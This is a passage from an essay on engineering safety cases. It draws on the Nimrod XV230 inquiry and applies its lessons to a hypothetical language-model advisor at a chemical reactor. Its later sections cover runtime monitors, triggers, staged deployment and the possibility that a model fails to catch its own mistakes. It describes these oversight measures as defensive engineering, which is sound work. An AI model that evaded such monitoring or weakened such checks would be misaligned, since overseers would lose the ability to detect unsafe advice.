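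All three organisations had a chance to deal with the hot pipe, which the safety case listed as hazard H73:

- **BAE Systems** never assessed it properly. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
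- **QinetiQ** sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
- **The ministry's team** had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It then rated H73 as "Tolerable".

Some hazards, including H73, were both open and unclassified, so the two categories together covered less than 70% of the hazards. At least two hazards in five were unresolved when BAE Systems handed over its work. Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, even one open hazard of this kind would have meant that the claim that the aircraft was safe was unsupported, though such a rule helps only if someone reads the list of hazards.

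H73 nominally went through three checks, but they were not independent, because each organisation relied on the others and all of them assumed the aircraft was safe. The reactor's owner could easily create the same arrangement, with a supplier that tests the advisor, a consultant who summarises the tests and a manager who signs the summary.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It is hard to dispute that it would have identified the risk, but it could have prevented the loss only if the ministry had acted on it. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. The ministry's logistics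 organisation was then working through more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives, and might have paid no more attention to a better safety case.

#### Who wrote it

According to Haddon-Cave's review, the ministry's own team did the last phase of the safety case and rated H73 "Tolerable", although he said in his 2017 speech that the ministry had outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturer. Writing a case in-house therefore doesn't guarantee a good one. The writers also need time, enough seniority to insist on changes, and knowledge of how people use the equipment.

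The advisor's supplier should provide test results for the safety case, but the reactor plant's engineers and operators should write the argument. The supplier knows the model best, but that doesn't ensure it will assess every hazard. BAE Systems' predecessors had designed the Nimrod's hot pipes, yet the BAE Systems staff who wrote the aircraft's safety case failed to assess them. Before anyone signs the case, the reactor's owner should ask for a list of every open hazard, with the name of the person who will resolve it.

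### A good record in place of analysis

Haddon-Cave blamed the failure of the safety case on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw no reason to look for danger, so they collected documents that confirmed the belief.

Thirty years without an accident would also be weak evidence that the reactor meets its limit. If its true accident rate were one in 100 years, ten times the limit, it would still have a 74% chance of running for 30 years without an accident.

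The Nimrod's safety record was also worse than it seemed. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s raised no alarm, and people came to see them as normal. Each safe flight with a fault makes the fault seem harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers had grown used to faults in its booster rocket seals.

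The reactor's owner could misread the trip system's record in the same way. If operators follow all of the 1.3 unsafe recommendations a year that get past the checker, the trip system has to act about 13 times in ten years. Thirteen successful trips would be weak evidence that the system is as reliable as the owner claims, because a system that fails once in 100 demands, 20 times as often as claimed, has an 88% chance of passing all 13. The owner should treat each trip as an accident that only the trip system prevented, and find out why the advice was wrong.

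Some records measure the wrong thing. An explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers in 1998. Wilkinson cites Andrew Hopkins's book on the disaster to make the point that figures for ordinary workplace injuries do not indicate the risk of a major accident. A plant could go five years without a fall or a cut hand and still be close to a runaway reaction. Surveys in which operators say they like the advisor do not indicate that risk either.

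### Twelve faults and six principles

Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's problems were common in military safety cases, and he listed twelve faults. An appendix to the inspectors' guide from ONR, the nuclear regulator, now includes the shortcomings he identified. Each one suggests a question about the reactor's case.

| Fault | What Haddon-Cave found | Question for the reactor's owner |
|---|---|---|
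| Length | Repetitive detail, partly to justify invoices | Can a shift supervisor read the main argument in one sitting? |
| Obscure language | Text that outsiders could not follow | Would an operator understand why the bypass needs a key? |
| Wood for the trees | Minor hazards treated like catastrophic ones | Does the trip system get the most attention? |
| Archaeology | Searches through decades-old design papers | Did anyone analyse the reactor as it runs today? |
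| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft | Have the authors spent a night shift in the control room? |
| Little operator input | Authors who did not consult crews and maintainers | Which hazards did the operators add? |
| Disproportionate cost | Spending out of proportion to the risk | Would the money buy a better trip system? |
| Age | Analysis of aircraft as designed, not as worn | Do the calculations allow for fouled pipes and old valves? |
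| Compliance only | A standard format and the answer the customer wanted | What did the owner change because of the case? |
| Audits of process | Checks on procedure, not on substance | Did the auditor try to get bad advice past the checker? |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Arguments that the aircraft was safe, with no search for reasons it might not be | Who tried to show that the advisor is dangerous? |
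| Shelf-ware | Documents that nobody opened again | When did someone on shift last use it? |

The reactor's owner has a good answer to the question about compliance, because work on the safety case led to a physical lock on the trip bypass and a second flow meter. If writing a case changes nothing at the plant, either the design was already excellent or the people who wrote the case did not search thoroughly for problems.

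Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "risk cases", since their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. He proposed that they be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Each type of aircraft would have one concise case, backed by a single register of risks, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role in writing the case.

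The new name does not seem to have caught on. Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls the documents safety cases, but it does adopt the main lesson, warning that a safety case does not reduce risk unless someone acts on its findings.

A short safety case also risks omitting assumptions that its top claim depends on, such as the advisor being off during the reactor's start-up. After Ladbroke Grove, Cullen suggested that a safety case state the methods and point to where the details are. For the reactor, a ten-page argument could state each assumption in a sentence and refer to the test reports for the rest. Spending should also be proportionate, since the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million,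 according to Human Factors 101.

#### Whether operators have read it

The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took no part in writing the original safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. They worked with the aircraft every day and might have told the authors about the fuel leaks.

A signed reading list would be poor evidence that the reactor's operators know their safety case. An assessor could instead ask an operator on shift which faults the action checker can't catch, or what to do if the advisor and the second flow meter disagree. If the operator can't answer, the case relies on assumptions about the operators that they don't know about. The operators should also read a draft, because they are the most likely to know, for example, that a maintenance crew often leaves a valve shut.

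### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a reactor is safe will naturally collect successful tests. If they are asked how it could explode, they are more likely to test how the advisory model responds to a stuck gauge.

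Haddon-Cave similarly warned that a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation can become self-fulfilling, since the author starts by writing the desired conclusion at the top. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should identify where more work is needed. The reactor's top claim partly fits this advice because it gives a maximum accident rate, but the people writing the case still have an incentive to show that the rate is low enough.

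In his review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson accepts her point about bias. He wants a strong regulator to challenge every case rigorously, and he thinks she gives too little attention to that role. He also considers the paper unbalanced because she relies heavily on Nimrod, "a seriously flawed safety case model", and discusses research that found benefits much less. In his view, most of her recommendations were already in place in well-run systems such as Britain's and Australia's.

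Wilkinson spent ten years at Britain's offshore regulator after Piper Alpha and was the main architect of Australia's, so he was defending systems he had helped to build. He is right that one terrible safety case cannot discredit the method, but witnesses at Ladbroke Grove described many of the same faults in another industry. *MASSC Issue 3* also lists problems that HSE found when it reviewed safety cases, including assertions in place of arguments, unjustified assumptions and major hazards that nobody had identified. The list does not show how common these problems were, but it makes Nimrod look less like an exception.

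Regulators also challenge a safety case late, after its authors have committed to a conclusion. Searching for defeaters starts the challenge earlier, though it can't stop the authors from wanting to succeed.

#### Fallacies

Biased authors tend to produce bad arguments, which reviewers find more easily if they know what to look for. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments in 2006 to help reviewers do this. Kelly described seven traps in a 2008 article, which Haddon-Cave recommended to the nuclear engineers. Several of these traps would apply to the reactor.

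An "apologetic" safety case admits that something does not work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable. For example, the reactor's owner might write that the checker misses a third of the advisor's real errors, but that experienced operators will catch them. The owner would be using this claim to avoid redesigning the checker, without evidence that the operators can catch those errors.

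Another trap is the "approximation to the truth", in which an author writes that all identified hazards have acceptable controls and refers the reader to a hazard log that falls well short of supporting the claim. A reviewer can catch this by reading the log. Doing so would have revealed the problem in the Nimrod safety case.

Kelly also warned about the illusion of pictures, in which a large, colourful diagram gives its authors and readers confidence even though the number of boxes doesn't show how good the argument is. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long. The reactor's three hazards fit on one page, and a reviewer should be suspicious if the diagram grows while the evidence stays the same.

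### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Both sides of the debate have made claims about accident rates that go beyond the evidence. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) states that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped after safety cases were introduced. Leveson suggested that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source.

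The British figures that Wilkinson cites start in the late 1990s, but the offshore safety case system began early in that decade, so the figures can't show whether it reduced accidents. Even a clear fall in accidents after Piper Alpha would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because the disaster frightened the whole industry, which also got new rules, a new regulator and newer equipment.

Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases. Suppose that each plant without a safety case has an average of one major accident every 1,000 years, and that safety cases halve the rate. Researchers would have to observe about 47,000 plant-years with safety cases and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need the two groups of plants to be alike in every other way.

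Researchers have therefore mostly asked people what they think. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because the review covered perceived benefits, it is better evidence that people found the work useful than that the work prevented accidents.

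Habli and colleagues found the same weakness in later research. They describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, and the main study of whether assurance cases work relied on published papers and interviews. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and none is likely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results.

Habli and colleagues propose studying how safety cases are supposed to work, step by step. One example compares three ways to justify aircraft software: a structured safety case, a log of hazards, and the documents that an existing standard requires. Researchers would first check whether engineers understood the software's dangers better, then count safety events over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar braking system but reduce accidents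 for an aircraft that taxis by itself. If that is right, the reactor advisor is a good candidate for a detailed case, because a language model is a new way of dealing with cooling faults, even though the faults are an old problem.

The reactor's owner could try a small version of the first step. Each engineer and operator would list the ways the advisor could cause a runaway reaction, once before work on the safety case begins and again when it is finished. If the second lists are no better than the first, they have probably learned very little from the work.

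### A language model as the author

Safety cases take a long time to write, so some engineers want language models to write them. The US aviation regulator's roadmap for AI mentions generating certification documents automatically. The reactor's owner already has a language model and could ask it for a first draft.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for evidence that these uses work. They found 14 publications. Seven proposed that models write arguments or parts of them, six that models suggest defeaters, and four that models translate arguments into a formal language. Eight publications described a test of effectiveness, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had demonstrated it.

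Some of the tests were quizzes on notation, such as how many elements a diagram can contain. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them does not show that a model can argue that a reactor is safe. Other tests checked whether a model could reproduce work people had already done. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the known ones. But the examples in these tests came from papers older than the models, so the answers might have been in their training data. The examples were also small and academic, whereas a real case depends on far more detail.

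Graydon and Lehman also give an example of a confident mistake. When they searched Google for safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, its AI summary described masks, gloves and body suits. A leading model in late 2026 would be much less likely to make this mistake and would probably write a better safety case than any model in the studies they reviewed, so the test results are a poor guide to current models.

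Their main objection applies however good the model is. They argue that thinking is the hard part of a safety case, and that automation mostly saves typing. Someone still has to check the draft, which is a different task from writing it, and nobody has measured how well people do it. A busy engineer given a fluent draft may be tempted to skip the thinking. They suggest comparing models with simpler help, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

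Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, considers whether engineers produce good cases because they struggle or in spite of it. If the struggle teaches them about the system, a model that removes it produces the document without the understanding. Habli and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their systems better. Nobody has tested this, but it is consistent with Vectra's finding about companies that had never examined their operations so systematically.

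People can also write plausible but false safety documents without a model's help. Pennington chaired an inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli food poisoning in South Wales that made 157 people ill and killed one. The butcher responsible had a written food safety plan. It listed quality awards that did not exist and gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat. It also left out the handling of bought-in products, and that handling caused the outbreak. The inspectors did not notice these faults. A model might have written a better plan, but the butcher would still have had to follow it.

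Haddon-Cave criticized padding in safety cases, and language models could make it much worse. A model can write 500 pages in minutes, far faster than a consultant, but the pages take just as long to review. A reviewer who can't finish reading them may sign off anyway, as happened with the Nimrod.

Reviewing may be a better use of a model than writing, because a bad review comment wastes a few minutes, whereas a bad sentence in a draft can end up in the approved case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models, all now old, to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models found some real problems, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but they also invented problems and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

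At the reactor, engineers and operators should write the hazard list and the main argument before they consult a model. They can then ask a model what they have missed, but it should be a different model from the one that runs the advisor, because that one may miss its own mistakes. The owner should record which passages a model drafted and who checked them against the plant. Before signing, the responsible manager should have to explain to an assessor, without the document or the model, how the reactor could still explode.

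## Keeping the case valid after changes

The manager who signs the reactor's safety case approves one version of the advisor for one plant and one pattern of use. Suppliers later replace their models, engineers edit prompts and procedures, maintenance crews fit new equipment, and operators find new uses for the advisor. After each change, the owner has to decide which evidence still applies.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
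|---|---|---|
| New model version | Records of the trip system, tests of the bypass lock, calibration of the flow meters | The advisor's error rate, and the share of its errors that the checker misses |
| Edited prompt | The same | The same, because the prompt accompanies every question |
| Edited document | The same, plus test results for faults that do not involve the document | Test results for the faults that do |
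| Modified plant | Test results for faults that the modification cannot affect | The hazard list, the checker's rules, and tests involving the new equipment |
| Drifting use | Test results for each kind of fault | The number of consultations and the mix of faults |

### After a model upgrade

Suppose the supplier replaces the reactor's model with a more capable one a year after approval. The upgrade does not change the trip system, the key that controls its bypass or the second flow meter. The case does not rely on operators to reject bad advice, so their ability to do so does not need retesting. Only two figures may no longer hold, the share of recommendations that are unsafe (2%) and the share of those unsafe recommendations that the action checker misses (32.5%).

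The owner can measure the first figure much faster than last time. The nine-month silent trial recorded 149 real faults and the readings for each, so the owner can run the new version on all of them at once, and process engineers need only a few weeks to grade the answers. The saved faults are a fair test only if nobody used them to choose or adjust the new version and the supplier has not trained the model on the plant's logs.

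A better model can weaken the owner's safety case until more evidence arrives, because the checker's old miss rate no longer applies and a new one is harder to measure. If the new version passes all 149 cases, the engineers have no new errors on which to test the checker. They could simulate more difficult faults until the advisor makes some errors. Otherwise, the cautious assumption is that the checker catches nothing. At a 2% error rate, four unsafe recommendations a year would then reach the operator. With a trip system that fails once in 2,000 demands, the accident rate would be 0.002 a year, twice the limit. Passing 299 cases without an error would support a 1% error rate and bring the accident rate down to the limit, with no margin.

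Frequent upgrades also make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass the test. If ten successive versions were all slightly less safe than required, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. The owner should skip upgrades that offer no clear benefit, which requires a contract that lets the plant keep the old version. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's nuclear regulator on two proposed uses of AI, similarly recommends supply contracts that make updates secure and traceable.

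Engineers should test every monitor after a software update. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reports monitors that were configured but did not receive the data they needed until developers repaired the surrounding software.

### Edits, new equipment and new habits

ONR accepts that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends an impact assessment proportionate to the change. With a language model, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding "keep answers short" to the prompt could make the advisor leave out a step in its advice on any fault, so the engineers would have to run all 149 cases again.

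After an edit to one document, the engineers may not have to repeat every test. If they recorded which passages the advisor retrieved for each test fault, they can run the searches again. Where a search returns the same passages with the same wording, the model receives the same input as before and the old result stands. The engineers need to retest only the other faults.

A change to the plant can undermine evidence unrelated to the model. If the plant adopts a catalyst that speeds up the reaction, the trip system may still activate on 1,999 of 2,000 demands, but too late to stop a runaway. The advisor's documents may also describe equipment that is no longer there.

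Operators' use of the advisor can drift even when nobody changes the system. The calculated accident rate of 0.00065 a year assumes 200 consultations a year, and it would reach the limit at about 308. The mix of faults also matters. If operators learn to bring the advisor their most confusing problems, hard cases might grow from a tenth of the 200 consultations to a fifth. About 2.5 unsafe recommendations a year would then get past the checker, up from 1.3, and the accident rate would rise to 0.00125 a year.

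### Indicators that reopen a claim

A dynamic safety case is one that the owner keeps up to date with information from the system's operation. Denney, Pai and Habli set out the idea in 2015, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still listed when and how to update a case as a research question for the most capable AI systems.

The owner attaches a measurable indicator to a claim and sets a threshold. If the indicator crosses it, the claim is open again until someone has investigated. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, calls these safety performance indicators. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as demands on the reactor's trip system. Leading indicators, such as a rise in how often the advisor reports low confidence, give earlier warning.

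Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data they happen to have. They go through the case's claims, evidence and assumptions one by one and write down what could happen in service to defeat each of them. For each potential defeater, they decide what to monitor, how to judge the data, and what result would trigger a review.

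Their example is a self-driving car whose safety case includes a claim about detecting pedestrians. The claim would be in doubt if the cars did worse on the road than in testing, so the owner counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet. The trigger is a rate 10% above the test result. Because the car did better in testing than its safety requirement, it still meets the requirement at that rate, which gives the owner time to act. Other triggers are an unapproved software version and a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration.

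The same method might produce the following list for the reactor.

| What the case relies on | What could defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of recommendations are unsafe | The advisor errs more often in service | Engineers' grades for every recommendation | Nine unsafe ones in a year |
| The control room has the version that the engineers tested | Someone changes the model, prompt or documents | Version records for all three | Any unapproved version |
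| Hard cases are a tenth of consultations | Operators bring harder problems | The share of hard cases | More than 15% over a year |
| Operators consult the advisor 200 times a year | They come to rely on it more | The number of consultations | More than 250 in a year |
| The two flow meters fail independently | One technician calibrates both on the same day | Calibration records | Any shared calibration |

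When a trigger goes off, the engineers trace which parts of the argument depend on the affected claim. If they find a good rebuttal, for example that a cluster of errors came from one unusual fault that the plant has since eliminated, they record it in the case. Otherwise they have to act, perhaps by restricting the advisor to simple pump faults while they investigate. The restriction then becomes part of the top claim. At worst, they switch the advisor off.

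The 10% trigger suits a fleet of cars that drives many thousands of miles a day, but it would be useless at the reactor, where the advisor makes about four errors a year. Even the trigger of nine errors is weak. It would go off by chance in only about one year in 50, but if the advisor's error rate doubled to 4%, it would fail to go off in 59% of years. The owner therefore has to depend more on indicators that produce data every week, such as the mix of faults, and on a new test whenever one of them changes.

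Hawkins and Ryan Conmy worked through a simplified example and left for later both trials by independent engineers and measurements of how well the monitors work. They also insist that a named organisation collect the data. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI in service in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found that the mechanisms in these studies rarely link signals from operation to the people accountable for acting on them. Each row of the reactor's list needs the name of someone who can restrict the advisor without asking the production manager.

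### Updating confidence while the system runs

A trigger gives a yes-or-no answer. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a way to adjust confidence in a claim continuously. Subjective logic represents an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r observations in favour and s against,

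b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is pure uncertainty, and the uncertainty shrinks as data arrive. The safety claim has an opinion ω(claim), based at first on tests before release. The indicator has its own opinion, ω(indicator), which the software calculates afresh for each short period of operation. It then updates the claim:

new ω(claim) = ¬ω(indicator) ⊠ (ω(claim) ⊕ ω(indicator)).

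The symbol ⊕ pools the two bodies of evidence, so a period without violations slowly raises belief in the claim. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which turns the indicator's opinion into an opinion that something has gone wrong. The symbol ⊠ applies that opinion as a challenge to the claim, which moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief. It moves more belief when there are more violations.

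The case study concerns a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then added some uncertainty because the test images might not have been good enough. In a driving simulator, a video frame counted as a violation if the program missed at least half of the nearby cones. The software updated the claim every ten frames.

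The challenge lowers belief far more than pooling the counts does. Suppose one of ten frames is a violation. Pooling alone would move belief from 0.9558 to 0.9556, because ten frames add little to more than 2,000 cones. The indicator's disbelief is 1/12, or about 0.08. If the challenge removes that share of the belief, about 0.88 remains. The researchers chose this method so that a violation would have an immediate effect, and they acknowledge that it departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. In one simulated drive, the program missed several cones, probably because some hid others from view. Belief in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly.

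A critic could object that the first belief of 0.9558 is roughly the share of cones the program found, which is different from confidence that the program is good enough. The method also pools cones with frames as if they were the same kind of evidence, and it assumes that successive periods are independent, though a badly placed row of cones could spoil several consecutive periods. The simulator has a record of where every cone is, so it can identify each miss immediately, whereas engineers at the reactor may need days to establish that a recommendation was unsafe.

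The rule for good news would be risky at the reactor too. Ten consultations without an unsafe recommendation would give the indicator a belief of 0.83, but an advisor that errs 5% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. The owner could investigate if the figure suddenly fell, but should not use it as a probability in the accident calculation.

#### Separate records for separate situations

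A single figure can also hide a weakness that appears only in certain conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. They tested the method on a program that detects people in photographs taken from cars. The program found about 65% of the people, both overall and on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, from which CUBICS estimates a rate of 25% with large uncertainty. Several of the 22 people may have been in the same photograph, which would make this weaker evidence than 22 independent cases, but it is a good reason to collect more.

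When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides a failure between the records. If the software gives an 80% chance of one situation and a 20% chance of another, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the first record and 0.2 to the second. It can then combine the records into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people in the photographs, this estimate matched the simple average but had about 21 times as much uncertainty, partly because some situations had little data.

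CUBICS accumulates evidence by counting and has no special penalty for a violation, so it would respond more slowly than the cone method to a sudden failure, but it is better at showing engineers where to test next. At the reactor, the engineers could keep separate records for easy and hard cases. The reactor has only about 20 hard cases a year, so even if the advisor handled all of them safely, its true error rate on them could still be as high as 14%.

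The method depends on putting each event in the right record. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed clear-day results under fog, the program's performance in fog looked better than it was, especially where there were few real observations. If the software classifies cases by the advisor's diagnosis, an advisor that mistakes a double fault for a single tripped pump could cause the same problem. The engineers should classify cases themselves, after they know what went wrong.

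### Releasing the advisor in stages

Evidence from real use is valuable, but developers can only collect it once the advisor is in use. A staged release limits the harm the advisor can do while there is little evidence. Utah, for example, has approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

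ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After the second stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

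By the rule of three, a record of no failures in 100 patients would bound the failure rate at about 3%, and no failures in 500 would bound it at about 0.6%. But the AI can advance without such a record if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, there are no serious adverse events and the state gives written approval. Five disagreements in 100 would meet the first condition, yet the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. Many disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, so this is not a rate of dangerous prescriptions. The absence of adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence about the AI, because the physicians would have stopped most of its bad prescriptions.

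A separate Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has stricter conditions. Its AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Raising the standard as supervision loosens makes sense, because later mistakes are more likely to reach a patient.

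The reactor's owner could not copy these stages directly. At 200 consultations a year, the first 100 would take six months and 500 would take two and a half years, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. There is also less time for human review, because a reactor without cooling keeps warming while a patient with acne can wait for a physician. The owner could start with slow faults, such as a gradually clogging filter, and allow the advisor to run only when a process engineer is on site to approve its recommendations. Success with slow faults would provide little evidence about fast ones, so the advisor would still need simulator tests and a silent trial for those.

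After an upgrade, the new version could run in a silent trial while operators keep using the old one. The owner should also decide in advance which events would return the advisor to the previous stage. ONR expects a similar progression in nuclear plants, with strict controls while an AI's reliability is uncertain and fewer controls once experience shows that some are unnecessary.

### Who may accept the case

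Utah's earlier pilots also led to a dispute over who should judge them. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the Office of AI Policy to suspend a programme in which the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before that changed. The department's summary of the Legion pilot adds that such an agreement does not endorse the technology or waive liability if a patient is harmed. A company in a pilot therefore can't cite the state's permission as proof of safety.

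No regulator appears to have accepted a safety case for a language-model advisor in a hazardous plant, though the evidence is reasonably direct only for ONR. ONR's general position in *Artificial intelligence* is that AI could make nuclear sites safer and more efficient, but that challenges remain in using it safely. ONR encourages companies to deploy AI and is working on how to demonstrate safety where failures would be more serious.

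The two uses in ONR's April 2026 report were reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. Both rely on models that do one task and don't learn in service. Such models are easier to check than a language model. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing rules, but says the report is not a formal regulatory position. The report's trial safety case had three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at first, and it continues to meet them. The first claim would be hard to support for the reactor advisor, because nobody can write down the right advice for every fault. ONR also expects the plant's owner to remain legally accountable, even if a supplier does some of the work.

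Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written under contract for ONR, generally rates advisory systems as low risk but warns that one could be high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions, as the reactor advisor could. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the British nuclear industry was early in the first of three phases. It places the first acceptance of AI for less critical tasks in the second phase, which it expects to take one to five years. AI in control rooms and general-purpose AI tools come in the third, over three to ten years. On that timetable, ONR was some way from accepting a language-model advisor.

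In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ONR and Canada's regulator published joint principles for developing AI for nuclear use and documenting the case for it. The principles are not an approval of any system, and the spread of NIVA's document search tools through American plants does not mean that an advisor has been accepted. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise closer to the reactor's problem, in which nuclear experts worked on a mock case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

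HSE is the British regulator for the chemical reactor, and it worked with ONR on the April report. The duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable applies to an advisor as it does to a pump. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An advisor that only proposes actions and whose model stays fixed between upgrades may fall outside that requirement. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the fact that there is no known case of acceptance by HSE, the American regulator or an EU authority is weaker evidence than Adelard's assessment of British nuclear power.

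The reactor's owner should therefore approach HSE before the silent trial begins, while the inspectors can still influence the tests. The owner and HSE should discuss which changes the owner may approve alone and which must go back to HSE, because the supplier may release a new model before the inspectors finish assessing the first.
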